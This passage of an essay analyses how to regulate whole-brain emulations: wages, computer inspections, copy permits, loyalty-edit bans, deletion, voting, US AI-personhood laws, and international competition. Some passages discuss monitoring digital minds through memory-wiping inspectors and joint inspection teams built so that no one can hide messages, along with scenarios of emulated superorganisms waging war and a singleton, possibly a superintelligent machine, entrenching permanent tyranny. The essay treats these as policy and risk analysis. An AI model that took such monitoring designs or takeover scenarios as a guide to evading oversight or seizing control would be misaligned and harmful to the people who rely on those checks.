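Few businesses of this size could pay $99 million, so inspectors would have to catch a much larger share of them. Hanson inferred that inspectors might need to check every computer that could run an emulation nearly as efficiently as purpose-built hardware. Otherwise they would need accurate estimates of how many workers it takes to make each product, to spot firms that declared too few. That seems unpromising, since a firm that used well-rested one-hour copies might need only a third as many computers as its rival. The law would also have to apply in every country.

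Hanson found it hard to imagine that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. He gave no calculation for this figure, and the table shows only why there would be some limit. But emulations could be much better off even within his limit. Doubling the contract lawyer's pay from $1,150 to $2,300 would raise what she has left after hardware and training from $50 to $1,200. She would still be very poor by human standards, but she could take a year off after every year of work.

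### Inspecting computers

Hughes replied that enforcement would get cheaper too. He broke the speed limit every day but had received two tickets in ten years, because Connecticut couldn't afford enough police to catch most speeders. If every car had a tracker, the state could fine drivers automatically, and voters would have to decide whether they really wanted the speed limit. He suspected that they might raise it to 80 miles per hour. He thought that cheap monitoring of computers would similarly leave the public to choose between security and privacy, though he admitted that democracies sometimes choose badly.

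Inspecting an emulation's computer, however, may invade privacy more than catching speeding drivers on public roads, because the inspector may be able to read the emulation's mind. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) nevertheless think that society must be able to monitor privately owned computers, since abuse inside one could go unnoticed. They want something like child protective services for digital minds. To preserve privacy, they suggest a digital inspector, similar to Hanson's police copies, who would report whether she found a crime and then discard her memories of the inspection. Everyone could examine her source code to check how she works. They concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

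This works less well if the inspector is an emulation. Publishing her software would reassure nobody if engineers didn't understand how it produced her behavior. Discarding her memories would mean deleting her or restoring her from an earlier snapshot. A government that checked a million computers a week would do this 52 million times a year, even though the checks might be meant to enforce a law against deleting people. A program that could recognize a running emulation without being a person would avoid this problem, but nobody knows whether such a program is possible.

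Inspectors who found hidden workers would also have to decide whom to punish. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of personal punishment don't deter minds who will sacrifice themselves for a group, so penalties may have to target their creators or the group's goals. In Hanson's example, that means fining John and freeing the copies.

### Permits and endowments for new copies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that governments would soon restrict this, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or by making parents post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. They argue that if we would accept such rules for ourselves, it may be acceptable to apply similar rules to digital minds. They can't justify limits on copying by treating emulations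 as lesser people, because they think a mind's moral status shouldn't depend on what it runs on or how it came to exist.

If the government issued permits for 100,000 contract lawyers, their wage would rise to $5,000, as it would under the minimum wage, but the lawyers might not keep the money. If people could trade permits, a lender could outbid everyone else by starting copies of the woman who will work for $1,150 and paying up to $3,850 a year for each permit. The permits' owners would collect the gain, much as the owners of computers would during a hardware shortage, and all 100,000 lawyers might be copies of her. The government could prevent this by also limiting the number of copies of any one person, but a clan might then edit a snapshot slightly and register the result as somebody new.

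Requiring an endowment would do more for each copy. In the growth model described earlier, a computer that can run one worker costs $2,500. If anyone who made a copy had to give her her own computer, free of debt, she would need only enough money for power and repairs, and she could leave almost any job. Lenders could no longer profit by making copies and recovering the price of the hardware from the copies' wages. The law would therefore mostly prevent the creation of copies intended as investments. An emulation who cared about her copy and had $2,500 to spare could still make one.

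Employers could use short-lived copies to get around an endowment requirement. If the endowment has to cover a copy's needs only for as long as she runs, an employer can run her for one hour and set aside 11 cents. If it has to cover the life she could otherwise have had, the 876 million one-hour copies in the earlier example would need endowments of about $2.2 trillion a year, compared with $100 million for their hardware, and employers would stop making them.

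A public stipend could not replace the endowment, because guaranteed incomes fail when anyone can make more recipients. Shulman and Bostrom add that equal stipends for humans and digital minds would become too small for humans to live on. If the government spent the money where it did the most good, nearly all of it would go to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

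Bostrom and Shulman also want regulators to stop anyone from creating minds who wouldn't have adequately good lives. An endowment guarantees that a copy can keep running, but a regulator applying this stricter test would need some way to tell whether the copy was likely to enjoy living.

### Shorter hours and time of one's own

Hughes proposed capping the working week at 50 hours, even if everyone took a drug such as modafinil, and requiring emulations to use at least 30% of their computing time for "personal, non-remunerative enrichment." Emulations would lack free time more than anything else, and both rules would give them more of it.

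If the contract lawyer worked 50 hours a week instead of the 84 that Hanson expects, at the same pace, she would bring in about $685 a year instead of $1,150, while her computer would still cost $1,000. The price of her work would have to rise by about two-thirds to make up the difference, and clients would then hire fewer lawyers. The increase might be smaller, since she would probably draft faster on Monday after spending Sunday with her friends.

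The 30% rule is weaker than it looks. A lawyer who sleeps eight hours a day already spends a third of her computing time asleep, so if sleep counts, her employer needn't change anything. If only waking time counts, she gets about seven hours a day to herself, which leaves just under nine for work, or about 62 hours a week.

Employers could also avoid the 50-hour limit by running a copy for 50 hours, deleting her and starting another from the same snapshot, in which case the law would have encouraged deletion. The 30% rule would be harder to avoid this way, because even a copy who ran for one hour would be entitled to 18 minutes of free time, though she might not enjoy it much if she were about to be deleted.

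A computer can record exactly how long it runs an emulation, but it would be hard to tell whether she was thinking about a merger while she walked along a virtual beach. An emulation who loves drafting might spend her free time on it anyway, which would give her clan an advantage over clans whose members spent theirs thinking about something else.

### A ban on loyalty edits

Hughes also wanted to ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal, just as governments had outlawed serfdom. Such a ban would help the people whose employers would otherwise have edited them, and the unedited workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs to edited ones. It would do little to reduce the population, because an employer who couldn't use an edited lawyer would usually hire an unedited one.

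A ban on editing workers to make them loyal would be hard to enforce, because a worker edited this way won't report her employer. The employer could also claim that the edit was meant to improve her concentration. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier snapshot of a mind watch the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. A clan that did this voluntarily might lose business to rivals that didn't, but a law could require it of every clan. The choice of snapshot would matter a great deal, because one from last year, taken after several earlier edits, might approve anything. An independent office could keep a snapshot of each worker from before her first job, but it would then hold a copy of every worker and would have to be very secure.

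A ban on editing would also not stop an employer from finding someone already loyal and copying her. Bostrom and Shulman say that consent isn't a reliable safeguard either, since one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. A minimum wage or a limit on the number of copies of one person would protect against this better than the ban.

### Deletion and the escape hatch

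If deletion is a death, a ban on deleting any emulation that has started running would protect task copies from it. But few task copies would then be made, because an hour's work earns far too little to pay for a long retirement. The ban would also have to include some duty to let copies run, since an employer could otherwise obey it by pausing each copy and never restarting her.

A cheaper rule would require employers to save each copy's final state. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for today's most advanced AI systems, and suggest that developers might reasonably spend about 0.1% of their budget on it. For the 100,000 computers in the earlier example, that would be $100,000 a year, or about a hundredth of a cent for each one-hour copy. If that were enough to save every copy, employers would create almost as many copies as they would without the rule. But the rule would help the copies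 only if someone restarted them.

A legal right to use Bostrom's "escape hatch" and die wouldn't directly stop anyone from being created, and it would do little good unless it covered snapshots. If the lawyer chooses to die at noon, her employer can start another copy from that morning's snapshot, and that copy will probably want to die by noon too. A useful law would stop him from running the snapshot again until someone had found out what was wrong. Inspectors could also count how many copies from each snapshot chose to die, which might reveal misery that the survivors were afraid to report.

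An emulation's right to end her own life conflicts with the rule about saving final states. Someone who wants her life to end won't want a stored copy of herself that others could restart. The law could make an exception for her, but employers who wanted to save money on storage might then claim that every copy had asked not to be saved.

### Why one vote per copy fails

If every copy could vote, people could buy elections by paying to run extra copies. At $1,000 a year per copy, a candidate could run a million copies of himself for an hour on election day for about $114,000. Making new copies wait a year before voting would raise the cost to $1 billion, but they could earn most or all of that by working while they waited.

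Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate how such minds are created or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of herself might have to share her vote with them. If an emulation made 99,999 copies, she and each copy would then have a hundred-thousandth of a vote.

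Giving all copies of a person a single shared vote removes the reason to make copies before an election, but it is hard on copies who live for years. A hundred thousand copies of one lawyer, each with their own friends and worries, would together have as much influence as one human landlord, even over the law that set their wages. Hughes's two-chamber legislature would give them more say in the chamber that represented bodies, but candidates could gain control of that chamber by paying for more copies.

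Even without cheating, emulations might greatly outnumber humans and vote to take their property. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. If digital minds had 99.99% of all resources and humans had the remaining 0.01%, humans could still be far richer than they are now, because the economy would be so much larger. To make this last, they suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. They recognize that it may be wrong to engineer people's preferences to secure their consent. A government that banned employers from editing emulations for loyalty would be doing much the same thing itself if it engineered this majority.

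### Whether present law would treat an emulation as a person

Some American states have passed laws that could prevent emulations from having legal rights. By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted measures denying consciousness, personhood or moral status to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Whether these measures apply to emulations depends on their wording.

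Tennessee's law is the clearest. It became law in April 2026, and FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarizes it as excluding "a software program" and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state code. An emulation is software, so the exclusion applies even if emulations aren't artificial intelligence. A Tennessee lawyer whose brain had been scanned would presumably be legally dead, and her emulation could not claim her savings. But the law changes only a definition, so the legislature could still grant emulations particular rights by name in another law.

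Utah's law is broader in its effect but less clear about emulations. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, legislative bodies and rule-making agencies in the state from granting or recognizing legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, which the chapter doesn't define. An emulation could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, since nobody designed it and she remembers growing up as a human. A court would probably answer that a mind running on a computer is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

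The list also includes inanimate objects, which certainly covers her computer and might cover her. The last item is any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being, and the law defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Taxonomic domains are biologists' broadest groupings of living things, so that item seems aimed at organisms and probably wouldn't apply to software. Utah's law therefore probably covers emulations, but a good lawyer would have grounds to argue that it doesn't.

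Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. It bars personhood for artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, so it raises the same questions as Utah's. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the law's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. It also explains that North Dakota's legislature removed a similar ban from a bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person," although people sometimes count North Dakota as a third state with a ban.

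Other proposals have not become law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient. It would define AI to include any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions," which would almost certainly cover an emulation. A similar package in Oklahoma passed the House but stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

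A state that denied emulations personhood could still protect them. Utah also denies personhood to animals, but cruelty to them is still illegal there. Such a state could probably limit copying, deletion and editing, because these limits restrict what other people may do. A minimum wage, an endowment or a vote would be much harder to provide, because the emulation would have to own money or hold a right herself. A clan of copies might try to keep its earnings in a company, since corporations remain legal persons, but the copies could not legally own the company.

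A court may strike down Utah's law. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state measures expires or requires lawmakers to reconsider it as the science changes. It suggests that the measures lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review. Without such a provision, an emulated person in Tennessee could not own the computer she runs on unless the legislature chose to change the law.

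## Protection when countries compete for emulation labor

A legislature can control what happens on computers inside its borders, but employers can have the same work done abroad. Suppose the contract lawyer's country sets a minimum wage of $5,000 a year and enforces it perfectly, while a small country with cheap electricity sets none. A law firm that employs 10,000 copies of her at home could buy the same work abroad, where copies earn $1,150, and save $38.5 million a year. Hanson called such places "free wage zones." He and Hughes disagreed about a great deal, but both thought that only global governance could prevent these zones, and that national rules on emulations' pay would fail without it.

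### Why emulations can leave more easily than factories

In 1993 the American company Hoover moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon, France, to Cambuslang, Scotland. Olney (2013) reports that a Hoover executive gave France's much higher non-wage labor costs as one reason. Such a move requires equipping a building and training new workers, whereas an employer of emulations would only have to send one snapshot of a trained emulation. A 100-terabyte snapshot (an invented figure) would arrive in about 13 minutes over a terabit-per-second connection, and the zone receiving it could start as many trained copies as it had computers for.

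The zone would also not run short of workers as long as it had enough hardware. When factories move to a poor country, they compete for the people there, so wages tend to rise and firms save less. In a free wage zone with enough hardware, copying would hold the lawyer's pay near $1,150 however many firms arrived.

Some work would not move abroad because communication would be too slow. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel to another continent and back, which would feel like 100 seconds to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. An emulated lawyer who negotiates with fast clients would therefore have to run near them, though one who drafts leases could run anywhere.

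### How a small gap in growth adds up

Bostrom argued that a country might be able to control how its own population evolved, but that selection would then resume between countries and favor those that pursued only output. He added that governments expecting this might drop their protections before any other country had overtaken them.

In Hanson's scenario this could happen quickly. Suppose two countries start out the same size. One is a free wage zone whose economy doubles every 30 days, and the other has protective laws that slow it to a doubling every 33 days. After two years, the ratio of their sizes is

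2<sup>730/30</sup> ÷ 2<sup>730/33</sup> ≈ 2<sup>2.21</sup> ≈ 4.6

so the zone's economy is 4.6 times as large. A similar slowdown would hardly matter at today's growth rates. If one country grew by 3% a year and another by 2.7%, the faster one would be 0.6% ahead after two years, and it would need more than 500 years to become 4.6 times as large.

But a free wage zone would probably start small. The table shows how long a zone with 5% of the world economy would take to catch up with all other countries combined if they all had the same protective laws. In this scenario, the zone's economy doubles every 30 days and investors can't move their hardware there.

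| Doubling time under protective laws | Zone's lead after two years, from an equal start | Time for a zone with 5% of the economy to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 30.03 days | 1.02 times | About 350 years |
| 33 days | 4.6 times | 3.8 years |
| 45 days | About 280 times | About 1 year |
| 90 days | About 76,000 times | About 6 months |

The first row roughly shows the effect of a rule that reduces output by 0.1%, such as a duty to save every copy's final state. The last row might represent a ban on deletion, if fresh copies do three times as much work per computer and growth slows in proportion to output. If the emulation era lasted only a year or two, a broad group of countries could keep protections that reduce output only slightly throughout it, even if a small country refused to join, but the group would be very unlikely to keep a ban on deletion.

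The protected country would still be getting richer. If its economy doubled every 33 days, it would grow more than four-million-fold in two years, though real factories would presumably hit some limit first. If its neighbors were peaceful, the country could accept having a smaller economy than theirs.

### When the faster country is also dangerous

Shulman doubts that they would be peaceful. He argues that a large growth advantage could quickly give one nation most of the world's wealth and military power. Other nations might abandon their regulations to avoid this, or the leading nation might impose its values on them by force. A nation with a big enough lead could disarm all the others.

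He also thinks a country of superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the group's aims, would be more willing to fight. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death if they attacked. A superorganism could regard the same losses as no worse than its everyday deletions, because it could replace the dead as soon as it had built new hardware. If its economy doubled every 30 days, it would return to its original size in about 100 days.

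The example is less convincing with three powers than with two. A third country of the same size that stayed out of the war and doubled every 33 days would be ten times as large as the victor when the fighting ended, and still about eight times as large 100 days later. Even if the superorganism did not fear losing its members, it would have good reason to fear failing in its aims. The danger is greatest when one country is so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about a third.

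Hanson's doubts about large superorganisms also apply to whole countries. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. If the benefits of sharing values more closely outweighed the drawbacks, he would expect groups somewhat larger than today's rather than a single worldwide group. The contracts he prefers would rest on property rights, which emulations would need anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving their copies.

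If he is right, an emulation country would contain many clans with different aims, and most of its residents would dread a war that killed 90% of them. But his alternative does nothing about free wage zones. Contracts need courts to enforce them, and a zone's courts would enforce whatever terms the zone allowed.

### Whether countries weaken labor standards to compete

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, tested whether countries that compete for employers weaken protections for human workers. Across 135 countries over 17 years, a country's labor standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The pattern was clearer in the enforcement of labor laws than in the laws themselves, and it was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

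An earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), describes the method. It scores countries on 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as limits on the right to strike, and compares each country's score with an average of the others that gives more weight to larger economies. In that draft, which used a somewhat different sample, a typical fall in standards elsewhere (one standard deviation) led a country to lower its own by 3.8%. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that competition could have this effect even if weaker standards don't attract investment, as long as politicians believe they do.

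Olney studied rules on hiring and firing in 26 mostly rich countries from 1985 to 2007. When a country weakened these rules by 1%, American companies' sales from their operations there rose by 0.2%. Sales of goods shipped back to the United States rose by 0.8%, presumably because a company can make such goods almost anywhere. A law firm that buys its contracts from a zone is a similar case. Olney also found that when competing countries weakened their rules by 1%, a country weakened its own by 1.1% to 1.8%, depending on how he weighted the competitors.

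Those last figures are hard to take literally. If every country had answered a cut with a larger cut, very little protection should soon have been left. But on the 0-to-6 scale Olney used, average protection fell only from 2.45 to 2.04 over 22 years, and some countries, including France, tightened their rules.

There is also evidence against a race. In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) looked only at countries whose competitors' labor practices had recently worsened, giving more weight to competitors that exported large amounts of similar products. They found no sign that these countries' own practices worsened in response. Their two samples, of 137 and 144 countries, together cover 1985 to 2010.

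That study covers competition between exporters, while the other two mainly covered competition for investment, so all three could be right. But Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also object that earlier research mixed cases where competitors' standards were falling with cases where they were rising. This criticism is fair and leaves the evidence for a race to the bottom among human employers suggestive but not strong.

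This evidence probably understates the pressure on emulations' standards. Human workers can vote and strike, factories are slow to move, and a country that attracts many factories runs out of cheap workers. Rising incomes also help. In the theoretical model from *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren), countries choose stricter labor standards with trade than without it, because trade raises incomes and richer people want better standards. Emulations near subsistence wouldn't get richer as the economy grew, so better protection would depend mostly on whether the humans who did get richer wanted to pay for it.

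The finding about enforcement seems the most likely to carry over to emulations. A government under pressure could keep its minimum wage for emulations but stop checking computers, which would look better than repealing the law and have almost the same effect.

### British pork

A British animal welfare law applied to producers at home but not to their foreign competitors. It banned sow stalls, narrow cages that confine a pig throughout her pregnancy. Parliament passed the law in 1991 and gave farmers eight years to change. The government estimated at the time that this would cost the industry about £9 million, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament.

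Foreign farmers could still use stalls and sell their pork in Britain. When a member of Parliament asked the government to ban imports that would have been illegal to produce at home, a minister answered that a ban would be incompatible with Britain's obligations to the European Union and the World Trade Organization (Hansard, 1999). A year later, another minister said that the Treaty of Rome made it illegal to ban meat imports on animal welfare grounds (Hansard, 2000). Britain instead pressed the rest of the EU to adopt similar rules.

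The British pig herd shrank by 40% between 1997 and 2007, according to Faunalytics' *The English Pig Industry, First Report Of Session 2008-09*, a summary of a parliamentary committee's report. People in Britain ate more pork over the decade, and the extra pork came from Denmark and the Netherlands. BPEX (2011), an industry body, complained that imports had risen steadily since 2002 even though retailers had said they supported British farmers' higher standards. The Grocer, a trade magazine, blamed cheaper imports for the herd's decline.

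The ban can't explain all of this. The herd was already shrinking two years before the ban took effect, and Faunalytics reports that a worldwide price slump in 1998 made even the most efficient British producers lose money. But the case shows how a welfare law can move some of the suffering abroad, because the ban protected the sows still in Britain while British shoppers paid for more sows to be kept in stalls elsewhere.

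The standard eventually spread. A partial EU ban took effect on January 1, 2013, almost 14 years after the British ban, and *Level playing field for UK pig farmers* (2012), a British government press release, said that 18 member states would comply on time. An economy that doubled every 30 days would double about 170 times in 14 years. Emulated diplomats working at a thousand times human speed could complete 14 years of negotiation in about five days, but any human voters and legislators who had to approve the result would still take months.

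The comparison with pigs is misleading in two other ways. The EU already had institutions that could make one rule for all its members, and the world has nothing similar. Britain could also lose two-fifths of its pigs without weakening its defenses, but a country that lost that share of its emulated engineers might be much easier to invade.

### Ships under foreign flags

Shipping companies have long been able to avoid strict labor laws by registering their ships in countries with lax ones. The Maritime Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization adopted in 2006, partly solves this problem. It sets minimum standards for sailors' rest, pay, food and cabins. It took effect in 2013, a year after 30 countries with at least a third of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it. A country that has ratified it can inspect any foreign ship that calls at its ports, even if the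 ship's own country has not ratified it, and can detain ships for serious breaches. Owners therefore gain much less by registering in a country with lax laws.

This is a better model for emulations than the British ban on sow stalls, because it works even if some countries never agree. Countries that bought large amounts of emulations' work could act as the ports by refusing contracts with any data center, wherever it was, that didn't meet their standards.

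However, a ship brings its crew into port, where an inspector can look at the cabins and talk to the sailors. A contract drafted by an emulated lawyer arrives as a file, which looks the same whether the lawyer was well paid or in agony. Ships also need ports to make money, while a free wage zone with its own mines, power plants and chip factories could grow without selling anything abroad, so port inspections would not stop it.

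### Four remedies

| Remedy | Countries it needs | How to check compliance | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import rules tied to welfare | Those that buy most of the zones' work | Certificates, and inspectors in foreign data centers | Zones stop trading and grow on their own |
| Control of chips and data centers | At first, the few that make advanced chips | Registers of chips, electricity use and site visits | The suppliers decide who can run |
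| Treaty with joint inspection teams | Every power that could outgrow the others | Copies from each side inspect together | Someone corrupts the inspectors or takes control of them |
| Singleton | All of them, willing or not | Its own police | Permanent tyranny |

**Import rules** would be the easiest to start. A government could ban uncertified contracts, or charge a tax of $3,850 for each year of a lawyer's work, which would cancel the zone's advantage in the earlier example. To set the tax, officials would have to know how much work went into each contract. Firms in certified countries could also buy contracts from a zone and resell them as their own. Many trading partners would object. Faunalytics' *Why The U.K. Should Apply Its Animal Protection Standards To Imports* reports lower welfare standards in 84 of the 88 countries that have, or are negotiating, tariff-free access to Britain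 for animal products. If standards for emulations varied as much, a strict rule would at first block most trade.

**Control of hardware** would also affect zones that don't trade, since an emulation can't run without a computer. Few countries would have to take part at first, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, now sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government could require every buyer to register its chips and admit inspectors. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

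But a zone that learned to make its own chips could escape these controls quickly. If its hardware doubled every 30 days, it would grow about 4,600-fold in a year, so the controls would have to be in place before the zone had a working factory. The controls would also give the suppliers enormous power. A country that could cut off another's chips could threaten to let that country's emulations stop running, and might do so for reasons unrelated to welfare.

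Shulman proposes **joint inspection teams** to enforce a treaty between governments that don't trust each other. He imagines two countries, each run by copies from a different superorganism. Every team would include copies from both countries and run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. All members would watch the same sensory feeds, and any of them could raise the alarm without the others' consent. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets seen during inspections.

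This deals well with one reason countries refuse inspections, which is that inspectors learn too much. It is also less vulnerable to Hanson's criticism than Shulman's picture of war is. Hanson accepts that workers who do the same task, and are all copies of one trained emulation, would find it easier to share values, and inspectors fit that description much better than a country's population does.

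The proposal raises the same moral problem as domestic inspectors who discard their memories, since it would rely on short-lived copies. It could also use up much of a country's output, because Shulman says there might be as many monitors as other residents, which would make half of all emulations monitors. This might still be affordable if every major power gave up the same share, but one country outside the treaty would gain a large advantage. The treaty would therefore need far more complete membership than import rules do.

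**A singleton**, a single decision-making power for the whole world, would remove the competition. Bostrom argues that it could protect less productive ways of life because no rival could overtake it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people enforced everywhere. It would not need to interfere much in daily life, as long as it could step in when something threatened its basic laws. He also suggests that a long war between emulations might produce a singleton in the form of an alliance whose members could never leave, and that it would be better to create one without the war.

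Shulman's scheme could also produce a single power if more and more governments joined the inspections. He warns that the same methods could enforce either a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism." A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person and replace each copy before its views changed. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

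Human tyrannies usually end because the ruler dies, soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, or another country intervenes. An emulated ruler need not die, soldiers copied from a tested snapshot would probably obey, and under a global authority there would be no other country to intervene. Hughes wanted any global authority to be accountable, so that people could replace it. That is the right requirement, but it is hard to meet when anyone with enough computers can create more voters by copying emulations.

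The case for a singleton is strongest if competition would destroy almost everything worth having, but Bostrom claims only that it might. If protections that reduce output by a few percent are enough to give most emulations good lives, a large alliance could maintain those protections for years by combining import rules with control of chips. The alliance would leave some emulations unprotected in free wage zones, but its members could still change the rules or leave if the alliance turned out to be a mistake.
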